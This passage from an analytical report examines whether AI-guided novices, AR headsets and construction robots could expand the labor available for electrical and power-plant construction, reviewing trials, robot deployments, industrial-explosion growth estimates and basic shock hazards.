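The figure for better workers comes from studies of output within single firms, mostly in manual jobs. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average, which implies 1.6 times at three standard deviations. A similar study implies 1.9 times. To match these figures, AI guidance would have to raise the typical worker to three standard deviations above the current mean, a level that only about one worker in 740 now reaches.

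The figure for better-run firms comes from studies of productivity differences between firms, which find that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. The last factor of 2 is based on Davidson and Hadshar's opinion, without supporting data, that office workers moving into manual jobs could easily double the amount of manual labor.

### Does the estimate fit electrical construction?

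Making workers more productive would probably less than double the electrical trade's output. By the earlier estimates, the country has about 600,000 journey-level electricians and 200,000 apprentices, and an apprentice does roughly 58 percent as much work as a journey-level electrician, halfway between the output of a beginner and a fourth-year apprentice. Bringing every apprentice up to journey level with AI guidance would add the equivalent of 84,000 electricians and raise the trade's output by about 12 percent. Doubling output would also require making experienced electricians much faster. AI could save them time looking for parts and reading drawings, but it can't do much to speed up pulling a heavy cable.

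A factor of 3 for better-run firms also looks high. If better management had eliminated the whole overrun in labor hours on Vogtle's Unit 3 in mid-2019, the same crews would have finished about 50 percent more work, and Vogtle was an unusually troubled project. The best firms tend to have better equipment, which Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge AI would improve more slowly. If those firms do well partly because they hire the best workers, multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice.

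The last factor may be too low for electricians. Doubling their number would take only about 820,000 people, compared with tens of millions for the country's whole manual workforce. If AI displaced a large share of office workers, a trade this small could in principle more than double.

If better workers multiplied output by 1.3, better-run firms by 1.5 and extra workers by 2, for example, electrical crews could do about four times as much work as they do now. That would still be a very large increase, but it depends heavily on how much of the work the newcomers could do.

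### Guiding a cable termination

Suppose a novice has to finish the end of a medium-voltage cable where it enters a switchgear cabinet. A camera on the worker's headset sends video to an AI system, which recognizes the cable, the parts in the termination kit and the step the worker has reached. The headset uses augmented reality (AR) to overlay images on the worker's view. *Guided Reality* (2025) describes three kinds of visual guidance: where to look, which object to use and how to act. The headset might therefore highlight the cabinet, mark the line to cut along and show a short animation of the cut. The AI system compares the result with an image of correct work before giving the next instruction.

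| Step | What AI guidance could do | What still depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the cable is dead | Show which cable to test and read the meter | Legal authority, since OSHA generally requires a qualified person to do this |
| Cut back the jacket and metal shield | Mark the cut and check its length | Some touch, which a novice can practice on scrap cable |
| Peel off the semiconducting layer | Show the motion and look for nicks | Touch, because the layer is only about a millimeter thick |
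| Clean the insulation and fit the termination | Check the order and position of the parts | Touch, because grit or trapped air may be out of sight |
| Attach the connector | Record the force the tool applied | Little, if the tool can report it |
| Test the cable | Run the tests and interpret the readings | Judgment, when a reading is borderline |
| Sign off and energize | Assemble the photos and test results | Legal authority, and judgment about the rest of the site |

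Touch matters when peeling a cable's semiconducting layer, because a knife that cuts into the insulation underneath can leave a small flaw that grows under voltage until the cable fails. An experienced electrician feels how deep the blade has gone, while a camera may show only a clean line.

Better tools can replace some of this skill. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) tested an AR guide linked to a wrench that measures how tight each bolt is. With paper instructions and the conventional method, 23 people made a mistake, and the job took an average of 623 seconds. With the AR guide and connected wrench, nobody made a mistake, and the average time was 339 seconds. Some of the gain came from showing people which bolt came next. A cable stripper with a preset depth would make it harder for a novice to cut too deep.

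Judging whether a circuit is safe is harder to automate. In a data center where commissioning has started before construction is finished, a circuit that was dead in the morning may be live by the afternoon. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) advises safety managers on these sites to verify workers' qualifications and decide who communicates each change. An AI system connected to every breaker could help track the changes. But if someone had hooked up a temporary generator without recording it, a novice following the system's guidance might touch a live conductor.

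### Trials of guided novices

Chalhoub, Ayer and Ariaratnam (2021) ran the trial closest to electrical construction, described in *Augmented Reality for Enabling Un- and Under-Trained Individuals*. They gave AR headsets to 91 people: construction professionals, including electricians, construction management students, and students with no construction experience. The two tasks were to assemble electrical conduit that a shop had already cut, bent and numbered, and to mark the positions of electrical devices on a wall with sticky notes. Each professional did only one of the tasks.

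| Group | Conduit: average time | Conduit: correct | Marking: average time | Marking: average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 285 seconds | 89% | 164 seconds | 27 mm |
| Construction students | 300 seconds | 61% | 114 seconds | 30 mm |
| No experience | 276 seconds | 71% | 103 seconds | 71 mm |

The novices worked as fast as the professionals or faster, but less carefully. Their marks were off by nearly three inches on average. Chalhoub and colleagues suggest they may not have understood why accuracy mattered. With the conduit, 6 of 21 novices (29 percent) made a mistake, compared with 2 of 18 professionals. The groups were too small for that difference to be statistically significant, but the novices' error rate would still be a problem for a contractor.

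This trial doesn't show how much the headsets helped the novices, because no novices tried the tasks with paper plans. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that AR cut professionals' conduit assembly time by 45 percent and their mistakes by 75 percent compared with paper. The headsets also displayed a fixed 3D model and couldn't answer questions or detect mistakes, which a modern AI system might be able to do.

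*Comparing Human Factors for Augmented Reality Supported Single-User and Collaborative Repair Operations* (Aschenbrenner, Leutert and colleagues, 2019) tested guidance on a harder electrical job. Its 160 participants replaced a faulty motor controller in an industrial robot's switch cabinet, which took about half an hour. Crossed cables in a real cabinet could cause a short circuit or make the robot move dangerously.

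Fifty university students did the job first, some with paper instructions and others with AR on a headset or tablet. None of the AR versions was significantly better than paper. Fifty apprentice technicians then did the same job faster and with far fewer errors. AR didn't make up for the students' lack of training, and the apprentices, who already knew what to do, were slower with AR than with paper.

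Another 60 apprentices had help from a remote expert. Those who had only a phone took longer than apprentices working alone with paper. Of the 60, those whose expert could see the cabinet and project marks onto it were the fastest. According to the study's detailed results, they were faster than every other group except the apprentices with paper, but according to its conclusion, they were faster than that group too. The expert could catch a cable in the wrong socket but couldn't tell from a distance whether a plug was loose.

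This suggests that an adviser who can see the work and respond to it helps more than fixed instructions. An AI system with live video would be more like the remote expert than the fixed instructions, and it could advise thousands of people at once. But these studies began in 2014, and the researchers think their headset was too primitive to be a fair test.

Newer trials are more encouraging, though none involved building power equipment. *Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0* reports that with AR guidance, 20 novices replaced a water pump seal in 30 percent less time and made about half as many errors. In *Generative Tutorial* (2026), an AI system monitored 24 people doing physical tasks and generated pictures and videos of the next step in their own workspace. The quality of their work improved, but errors in the generated images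 affected how they interpreted the instructions, and such an error could kill someone working on a switchgear cabinet.

### Does guidance help people learn?

The trade needs some guided novices to learn enough to become supervisors and testers, who have to recognize when the guidance is wrong. A contractor, however, might not care whether novices learn anything, as long as the headset always works.

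The evidence on learning is mixed. In *Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025), 23 automotive apprentices repaired a damaged windshield with instructions on either smart glasses or a phone. Both groups took about 48 minutes at first. When they repeated the job four weeks later, the glasses group took 34.9 minutes and the phone group 40.1. The glasses group had also done better work the first time, but that advantage faded. *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023) describes an earlier trial in which people assembled part of a marine engine. AR cut their errors by 31 to 84 percent, and most said they no longer needed it after two or three attempts.

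*New workers or new tasks* reports a trial of 34 professional naval maintenance workers who completed 3,128 small tasks. They worked faster with AR guidance than with instructions on a desktop computer, especially if they were inexperienced or had just switched to a different kind of task. But the study recommends more thorough training with written instructions for anyone who will later have to work without the headset. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, explains why helping someone do a task can conflict with teaching it. Immediate correction may help them finish the current task, while delayed hints may help them remember how to do it.

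### A trial in a biology laboratory

The largest trial of AI help for novices doing difficult hands-on work was in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without an instructor, on tasks such as growing human cells and assembling DNA.

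Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did somewhat better on individual steps, leading at 21 of the 22 the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.74 and 2.62.

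The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. So few people finished that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core sequence.

AI seems to help novices much more with computer work than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to hold and move things. Electricians' work is much like laboratory work in this respect.

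These results may understate what AI could do now. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. They also had to know what to ask, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. A system that monitored the work through a camera and flagged mistakes would not depend on users knowing what to ask, and Hong and colleagues suggest that AR might suit novices better.

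It is unclear how much newer models alone would help. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, analysts and managers, and found that each year of model progress cut the time they took on tasks by 8 percent. At that rate, the models of late 2026 would cut task time by only about 10 percent compared with those of mid-2025. But the study covered office work, and a novice doing electrical work may benefit more from a model that can follow live video than from one that is a little faster.

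Even a large improvement might not be enough for electrical work. If unaided novices made half of their cable terminations correctly, a 1.4-fold gain would raise that to 70 percent. Participants in the laboratory could also try again as often as they liked, while an electrician may not get a second attempt once the cable is energized.

AI models also still give bad advice about repairs. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) tested six models on 991 questions about phones, computers and lost data. GPT-5.4 did best, but all six often failed at diagnosing circuit boards and at troubleshooting safely, for example by suggesting risky repairs before the owner had saved the data. Newer models may do better, and a termination kit comes with exact instructions, so there is less to diagnose. AI guidance is therefore more promising for installing new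 equipment than for diagnosing old equipment that has failed.

### What contractors and utilities use now

Contractors and utilities mostly use AI for design, paperwork and inspection. In EC&M's *Inside the Electrical Industry's AI Learning Curve*, an executive at the engineering firm Black & Veatch says he has used AI to turn emails into presentations. Henderson Engineers uses it to decide where to put outlets and lights in a room. The electrical contractor Rosendin has used AI for six years, starting with predictive analytics. Jad Chalhoub, who ran the conduit trial, is now its senior director of innovation. These tools save engineers time but don't let a beginner wire a panel.

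Some products help people in the field. Looq AI sells software that turns photographs of a utility pole into a 3D model, which engineers use to check whether the pole can carry its load. The company says this cuts the total work per pole from 30 minutes to 7, and the field portion from 15 minutes to 2. It also says the software could save 19 million hours a year in the United States. At a saving of 23 minutes per pole, that would require surveying about 50 million poles a year, or at least a quarter of all the poles in the country, so the estimate is a best case.

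ThreeV (2026) offers utilities an AI inspection service in which experienced lineworkers still review every piece of equipment. Their decisions help train AI models for later inspections, so the service may eventually save labor but uses scarce lineworkers now. *Electric and Gas Utility Picks Platform to Digitize Crew Safety Briefings* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that a utility has signed a five-year agreement for software that digitizes crew safety briefings and checklists for high-risk tasks. This could be a first step toward AI guidance, which requires information about the crew's task and its hazards.

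The product closest to AI-directed labor is the smart headset for maintenance technicians. Eco News' *Smart Glasses tech helping solve critical skilled technician shortage* (2026) promotes AI-enabled AR glasses that help less experienced workers service equipment in remote places. The article reads like an advertisement and covers maintenance in general. There seems to be no published example of a contractor using AI to direct untrained people in wiring a power plant or data center.

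### Would office workers become electricians?

Finding recruits might be the easiest part. Roughly 18 million Americans work in office and administrative support. If AI displaced many of them and 2 percent of the 18 million became electrical workers, that would add 360,000 people, slightly more than the high estimate of the workers needed to wire an extra 50 GW of data centers a year.

The pay would attract some office workers. Starting pay for apprentices at the IBEW's Local 26 works out to about $52,000 a year, comparable to what many clerks earn. A software developer might earn about twice as much as the median electrician, and would probably spend months looking for another office job before taking a pay cut. Many office workers also couldn't or wouldn't climb ladders, work outdoors or move to a rural site for a year.

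The earlier estimates of labor supply, in which a 10 percent raise brings in only 2 or 3 percent more labor, would be a poor guide here because they come from a time when people could turn down construction work and keep their office jobs. If those jobs disappeared, many more people might enter the trades even without a rise in electricians' pay.

Electrical apprenticeships already have far more applicants than places, so attracting more applicants wouldn't help by itself. AI guidance would help mainly if it let each electrician supervise more beginners. Displaced workers might also worry that robots would soon take their new jobs, so they would be more willing to risk a month of training than four years.

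### Could an AI system supervise?

How much AI guidance helps could depend on supervision. In the earlier example of a data center job, helpers took over 40 of the electricians' 100 hours and needed 10 hours of supervision. Suppose AI guidance lets novices take over another 30 hours of routine wiring without any extra supervision:

100 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 40 hours

The same electricians could then do 2.5 times as much work as before. If AI guidance instead doubled the need for supervision, they would spend 50 hours on the job and could do only twice as much work as before.

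State rules might not allow such a crew. If novices took one and a half times as long as electricians, they would work 105 hours for every 40 the electricians worked. Each electrician would then need two or three novices, but Massachusetts allows only one apprentice per electrician. No state seems to count an AI system as a supervisor, and AI systems have no license that a state could revoke if they let bad work through.

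States could give AI guidance a role without going that far. They could let an electrician supervise more apprentices if cameras recorded every connection and the electrician checked a sample. They could also create limited licenses for a few tasks, such as wiring one type of low-voltage cabinet, much as China issues separate certificates for different kinds of electrical work. The electrician or contractor would still be legally responsible for the work.

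Unions would have reasons to object beyond protecting their members' wages. An electrician responsible for the work of five novices might see little of it in person. Employers could also use constant filming to punish people for slow work. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity might come with less freedom for workers.

On the other hand, cameras and connected tools could give inspectors better evidence. Once a crew has closed a wall or cabinet, an inspector can't see how they made each connection. A recording might show this, along with the torque on every bolt.

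Licensing boards will probably want proof that guided novices can do safe work before they change the rules. A training center could test this by having guided novices, apprentices and licensed electricians each terminate several hundred medium-voltage cables, then running the cables at high voltage until the bad terminations fail. Accelerated tests like this can take months, so a state that didn't start them until a takeoff began might not have the results in time.

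## What can construction robots do?

Robots can already set solar panels, drive piles and fly the first rope along a new power line, but they still work alongside crews. Today's robots could save only a few percent of the field labor on a solar farm, a transmission line or a gas plant. Whether that would change quickly in a takeoff depends more on how well AI learns to control robots than on how many robots factories can make.

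### Setting solar panels and driving piles

Crews on a solar farm lift panels of about 80 pounds onto steel racks and fasten them. A crew sets 250 to 300 panels a day by hand, according to The Robot Report. Maximo, a company that grew out of the American utility AES, makes a robot that does the lifting. According to heise online's *Maximo robots install solar modules almost twice as fast as humans*, the machine drives between the rows with a load of panels, and its arm picks them up and places them.

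In March 2026 Maximo finished setting 100 MW of panels at Bellefield, in California, where it had expanded from one robot to four. The company told PV Tech that each robot sets 400 to 500 panels a shift, and that its crews set as many as 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region (PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026)). Over an eight-hour shift, those figures imply two or three people per robot, about the same as a crew working by hand, so the robot seems to double the crew's output rather than replace the crew. People still supervise the robot, and electricians still wire the panels.

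Maximo has grown more slowly than AES hoped. When the robots had installed nearly 10 MW, AES said they would help build up to 5 GW over three years. In August 2024 the company was aiming for 100 MW by the end of 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *More solar power 2x faster with Maximo robots* (2026). Maximo reached 100 MW, or 2 percent of the 5 GW, about three months late.

Making enough of these robots shouldn't be hard. A robot that sets 450 panels a shift for 250 shifts a year would install about 62 MW. At that rate, roughly 700 robots could set every panel in the 43 GW of large solar farms that the government forecast for the United States in 2026.

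Other companies advertise similar machines. Trina, a Chinese panel maker, claims that its robot places up to 90 panels an hour, three to four times as fast as people working by hand (Solarserver's *Trina* (2026)). Terabase instead puts an assembly line on the site, where robots help assemble the panels before autonomous vehicles carry them into the field. A developer is using the system on part of a Texas solar farm (pv magazine's *Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project* (2026)). Charge Robotics, which MIT News has profiled, has tested a portable factory that assembles whole sections of a solar farm.

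Before crews install the panels on a solar farm, they drive thousands of steel piles into the ground to support the panel racks. Built Robotics adds pile baskets, satellite positioning and software to an ordinary excavator. The machine finds each position, drives the pile and records the result. At the launch, the company said two people could install 300 piles a day with the system, compared with 100 for a conventional team, according to pv magazine (2023). By September 2025, the robots had worked on five projects for Blattner, a large solar contractor, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025). Neither company seems to have published the daily output on those sites.

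A newer machine from Xpanner positions each pile, checks that it is vertical and drives it to a set depth after an operator starts the sequence by remote control. Xpanner says the machine works 45 percent faster than the previous model. As EcoPortal's *Un robot automatiza una de las tareas más repetitivas* (2026) points out, this figure compares two of the company's own machines, and nobody has published an independent test.

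### Stringing lines with drones

Infravision makes drones that carry the first light rope along a new transmission line, replacing a ground crew or helicopter. Lineworkers then use that rope to pull through heavier ropes and finally the conductor.

The best field result comes from Louisiana, where the utility Entergy is building 230-kV and 500-kV lines across more than 150 miles of farmland and marsh. Entergy's construction supervisors said that on some sections, drones cut the time to install the rope from about seven days to a day and a half, according to T&D World's *Drone Stringing Technology Expedites Entergy's Transmission Line Construction Project*. Drones probably helped most on these sections, since marsh is hard to cross with trucks. The drone team can also work ahead of the main crew, which frees lineworkers for other tasks.

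Drones have also started to install small devices. In November 2026, a Scottish utility used one to attach a sensor to a live transmission line, a first for the UK according to Scottish Construction Now's *And finally… SSEN Transmission carries out drone installation for electricity network*. The sensor helps operators work out how much current the line can safely carry in the present weather.

### Pulling cable, drilling and welding

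Electricians have used powered winches to pull heavy cable for decades. A winch replaces most of the people who would otherwise haul on the rope, but someone still has to feed the cable in, lubricate it, and watch that the tension doesn't damage it. Bends make this difficult because friction multiplies the tension at each one:

tension leaving the bends = tension entering × e^(friction coefficient × total angle in radians)

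There seems to be no published field result for a robot that pulls cable, lays it neatly in trays and ties it down without a crew. If a cable enters a conduit under 100 pounds of tension and goes around four right-angle bends (6.28 radians in total), the winch has to pull with about 350 pounds when the friction coefficient is 0.2. If the lubricant runs out and the coefficient rises to 0.4, the winch has to pull with more than 1,200 pounds. An experienced electrician notices the cable starting to drag and stops pulling.

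Robots for layout and drilling are further along. A layout robot drives across a concrete floor and prints the positions of walls and equipment from a digital model. This could prevent errors like those of guided novices, who were off by nearly three inches when they marked walls. A drilling robot, such as the one the toolmaker Hilti sells, uses a surveying instrument to find its position and drills ceiling holes for the anchors that hold up pipes and cable trays. A worker still moves the robot from place to place, changes the bits and installs the anchors.

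Drilling is tiring, but it accounts for little of the labor of building a data center. If each megawatt needs 2,000 holes and a worker spends five minutes on each, drilling takes 167 hours per megawatt, or 1.4 percent of the 12,000 hours that SemiAnalysis estimated for mechanical and electrical work.

Pipeline builders automated much of their welding long before the AI boom. A machine cuts the pipe ends to an exact shape, and a clamp inside the pipe lines them up. Small carriages carrying welding torches then run around the pipe on a steel band. A series of shelters moves along the line, and the operators in each add one layer of weld before moving to the next joint.

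Much of the speed comes from the narrow groove. In pipe with a wall three quarters of an inch thick, a V-shaped groove with sides sloping at 30 degrees has a cross-section of about 0.32 square inches. A narrow groove with sides sloping at 5 degrees and a gap of a tenth of an inch at the bottom has a cross-section of about 0.12 square inches, so it needs less than half as much weld metal. On open ground, a large crew with these machines can finish roughly a hundred joints a day. Welders still do most of the repairs and the joints between separately built sections by hand.

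Automatic welding suits a gas plant less well because the plant's pipes vary in size and often run too close together for the welding carriage to fit. In a factory, though, a machine can turn the pipe under a fixed torch, so for power plants automatic welding is mostly another reason to prefabricate.

### China's live-line robots

Chinese utilities use two-armed robots to work on distribution lines, commonly at 10 kV, without cutting off customers' power. A truck with an insulated boom lifts the robot to the wires. Cameras and laser scanners locate the parts, and the arms strip a wire, attach a clamp or replace an insulator.

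Robots still need a crew, which works from the ground. State Grid Ningdong Power Supply Company's *State Grid Ningdong Power Pioneers Intelligent Live-Line Maintenance* (2026) describes a job in May 2026 in which a robot installed devices that keep birds away. Staff inspected the robot and tools, directed the truck, and controlled the robot remotely throughout.

Other robots have done harder jobs. One in Zhenjiang replaced a damaged insulator in 20 minutes (China Daily, *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair*, 2025). In July 2026, two robots in Quanzhou worked on the same pole to install a switch, a job that would otherwise have cut off power to more than 800 households for eight hours. State Grid Quanzhou reported that this was 30 percent faster than using one robot, but gave no comparison with a human live-line crew (*双机器人“云端”协同*, 2026).

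Nine of State Grid's local units in Heilongjiang province already use these robots, which operators control from tablets, according to *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The robots can connect new lines, trim branches and replace surge arresters.

On 500-kV lines, Chinese robots mostly do maintenance. One tests a string of 35 insulators in six minutes, according to its developers, who say this is about 80 percent more efficient than sending someone up the tower (Science and Technology Daily's *输电线路零值绝缘子智能化诊断机器人制成* (2026)). A person would therefore need 11 to 30 minutes, depending on what the developers mean by "efficient." Another robot, for scraping ice off conductors, passed its first test on a live line in December 2026, though the ice removal was only simulated (Huasheng Online's *湖南造“除冰机器人”试验成功* (2026)).

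So far, these robots have mainly improved safety and reduced outages. They would save little labor on a new transmission line, because the line is not energized for most of its construction. But if one operator could eventually control several robots, utilities could free some lineworkers for construction.

### Why outdoor work came first

Wang Yongli, a researcher at North China Electric Power University, told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that the grid's robots will take over repetitive and dangerous work before complex and critical work (Yicai's *电网引入具身智能* (2026)). Solar construction fits this pattern because the work is repetitive. Maximo's robots have completed 180,000 installations, all much alike, and the position of each panel is known in advance.

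Cable terminations vary much more than solar panel installations. One switchgear cabinet may have its terminals at knee height and the next behind a steel support. Unlike a solar panel, a heavy cable also bends, twists and springs back when a robot lifts it, so the robot has to keep correcting its grip.

The robot also has to control how hard it pushes. The Quanzhou robots can position a tool to within 4 mm, but the semiconducting layer on a medium-voltage cable is only about 1 mm thick. If the cable resists with 50 newtons for every millimeter the tool presses into it, a 4 mm error produces 200 newtons, or roughly 45 pounds of force. The robot therefore needs to sense the force and respond before the blade cuts too deep.

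Special tools can solve part of this problem. China's live-line robots already strip overhead wires, which have a simpler covering than medium-voltage cable. A cable stripper with a preset cutting depth could help both robots and novices.

Mistakes also have worse consequences in electrical work. A crew can see a crooked pile and pull it out, but a bad termination can go unnoticed until it fails. A robot that touches the wrong part of a live cabinet can immediately cause a short circuit.

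Fault finding is harder still because it has no fixed list of steps to repeat. A technician with a dead circuit has to form a theory, choose a test and change the theory when the reading doesn't fit. AI may be able to do this reasoning before robots can open the panels and attach the test leads.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots can do some useful work with their hands, but they aren't reliable enough to wire a substation. At a contest for power-industry robots in the autumn of 2026, many teams failed at operating cabinet doors (Yicai, *机器人投入电力现场*, 2026). Liang Shouyu, an AI specialist at China Southern Power Grid, blamed the robots' weak decision-making during long tasks. He said many robots on the market perform movements their makers programmed in advance.

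Long tasks are difficult for robots partly because small failure rates compound. Suppose a job has eight steps, such as reaching a cabinet, opening its door, pressing the right button and closing the door. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes the whole job only 66 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it completes 92 percent of jobs, and at 99.9 percent it completes 99 percent.

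Another of Liang's examples is checking whether equipment is live. The robot has to pick the voltage detector from several tools and hold its tip on a small test point. People in the industry told Yicai that robots are still in small trials and that it will be several more years before utilities can use them widely.

Robots are doing better at inspection. China Southern Power Grid says that humanoid and four-legged robots at one of its Guangzhou branches have replaced more than 80 percent of repetitive manual inspections and identify faults with over 90 percent accuracy. Missing one fault in ten can be acceptable if the robot inspects far more often than people did, but a robot that got one electrical connection in ten wrong would do more harm than good.

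State Grid reportedly planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026, including 5,000 robot dogs and 500 humanoids for live-line work. United Daily News' *陸國家電網砸錢 採購機器人* reports a budget of 2.5 billion yuan for the humanoids, or 5 million yuan (about $700,000) each. The figures come from an internal plan obtained by the Chinese outlet Jiemian. State Grid hadn't responded to a request for comment, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc chi hàng tỷ USD xây dựng lực lượng robot*. The purchase plan doesn't show whether the robots can do the work.

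### How much field labor could today's robots replace?

The estimates below show how much labor builders would save if they used today's robots wherever they are suitable. These estimates are rough because nobody has good data on how long each task takes. A federal laboratory tried to measure solar installation labor but failed because its partner couldn't collect the data (*Solar Design/Install Labor Quantification*, 2024).

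| Project | Work robots could speed up | Field hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | Setting panels and driving piles | 4–8% |
| High-voltage line | Installing the first rope | About 2% |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | Some pipe welding | About 2% |

Setting the 180,000 panels of a 100-MW solar farm by hand takes about 14,400 labor hours, at 12.5 panels per person per hour. At Maximo's rate of 24, it takes 7,500, a saving of 6,900 hours. If the farm also has 20,000 piles and a conventional pile crew has four people, Built Robotics' claimed speed would save another 5,300 hours. The combined savings are 4 percent of the 300,000 hours the farm would need at 3 hours per kilowatt, or 8 percent if it needs only half as many. On-site factories might save more by also assembling the racks.

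For the transmission line, suppose the drones save eight lineworkers five and a half ten-hour days on a four-mile section. That is 440 of the 24,000 hours, before subtracting the drone team's own time.

Pipefitters do 22 percent of the field labor on the gas plant. If welding takes a third of their time, and machines halve the welding time for half of the joints, the plant would need 22 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1.8 percent, less field labor. Electricians would save almost no time on any of these projects.

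### Could the number of robots double every year?

Some people expect robots to spread much faster once AI can control them well, because robots could then build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold estimate for guided workers covers the period before then. After that, they think the number of robots might at first double in about a year, and they offer two calculations to support this.

In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that output went into new buildings and machines, manufacturers could reproduce their entire stock in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar think that superhuman AI managers could make this two to four times faster, cutting the time to about a year or less.

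Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and matches the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that cost is based on using existing factories. To double the number of robots every year, companies would have to keep building new factories and recover the cost of each in one year instead of perhaps ten. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about one because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

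They put less weight on the payback calculation, and their conclusion is less firm than "about a year" suggests. They conclude in an appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", and they note that the most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years.

The factory calculation leaves out the mines, power plants and other industries that supply manufacturers. Binder (2026) tries to include them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for the online publication AI Frontiers. He combines data on the equipment and buildings of 402 American industries with government input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others. He calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it produced. He finds that output would double about once a year, or in "well under two years" once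 construction delays are included.

Today's economy grows much more slowly than an automated one would because new factories need new workers, and companies can't manufacture workers. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder argues that if robots could staff the factories, reinvesting far more would be profitable. Even if the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

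Construction time matters a great deal to this argument. A simple model shows why, if new equipment produces nothing until crews have finished building it:

growth rate = 0.69 × e^(−growth rate × construction time in years)

With no delay, the growth rate is 0.69, so output doubles every year. If everything takes a year to build, doubling takes 1.6 years. If everything takes three years, as a gas plant often does, doubling takes 2.4 years. Doubling in 2.4 years is slower than Binder's estimate but would still be extraordinarily fast.

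### Building the first robot factories

These estimates all assume that AI can control a robot about as well as a person controls their body. Binder defends this assumption by noting that people have long done skilled work through simple machines. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks. If the hardware is good enough with a human in control, it should be good enough with an equally capable AI. This is a strong argument that robots could eventually terminate cables, but it is weaker evidence of how fast or reliably they would do it, and remote manipulators are often slow.

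Power construction is limited much more by what robots can do than by how many can be built. If AI solved the problem of controlling them, about 67,000 robots could do the 200 million hours of field labor needed to build 50 GW of gas plants a year, assuming each worked 6,000 hours a year at half a person's speed. Morgan Stanley forecast sales of more than 28,000 humanoids in China alone in 2026, according to VnEconomy. Two or three years of production at that rate would supply enough robots, although most of today's humanoids are too weak or fragile for a construction site.

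An industrial explosion would need far more robots. If production started at 28,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take more than eight years to reach 10 million. Growth could be faster if carmakers converted their factories, since cars and humanoids use similar parts. Revenue at China's larger robot companies grew 24.5 percent in the first half of 2026, according to an article on the website of the National Bureau of Statistics. At that rate, revenue would double in a little over three years. Unit sales may be growing faster than revenue if prices are falling.

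Robots wouldn't use much electricity themselves. If 10 million of them drew an average of 500 watts each, they would need 5 GW. The industries that supply and use them would need much more. Binder expects American electricity generation to take about four years to double, and that growth would have to start before robots could do much of the construction.

The United States has roughly 1,300 GW of generating capacity, so doubling it in four years would mean adding 325 GW a year. At 4 hours of labor per kilowatt, that would take 650,000 workers. China added 550 GW in 2025, so construction on that scale is possible. But China started from a much larger base, and at its recent growth rate of 10.9 percent, its capacity would take almost seven years to double.

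Robot factories would need construction crews too. Doubling the $5.4 trillion of American manufacturing equipment and buildings in two years would cost $2.7 trillion a year. If a third of that went to construction, it would add $900 billion a year to an industry that now does about $2.2 trillion of work annually. Binder expects investors to at first bid against everyone else for construction workers. The early part of a robot boom could therefore worsen the shortage of electricians.

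He is less worried about jobs that robots can't do. If people were still needed for one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works well if the remaining task is carrying boxes, but most of the freed workers would need years of training before they could do commissioning.

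## What goes wrong when crews are inexperienced?

Live equipment can kill inexperienced workers, and their mistakes can damage equipment or shut it down later. Fairly good evidence shows that people new to a job get hurt more often. It is harder to show that they leave more defects, because defect records seldom include the crew's experience.

### Shock, arc flash and lockout

A shock is electric current passing through the body:

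current = voltage ÷ resistance

A beginner who has felt a few tingles from 120-volt wires may wrongly conclude that 120 volts is safe. Wet skin can lower the body's resistance to about 1,000 ohms. Touching a 120-volt wire would then drive 120 ÷ 1,000 = 0.12 amps through the body, enough to stop the heart from pumping. Dry skin can have 100 times the resistance, so the same wire might cause only a tingle.

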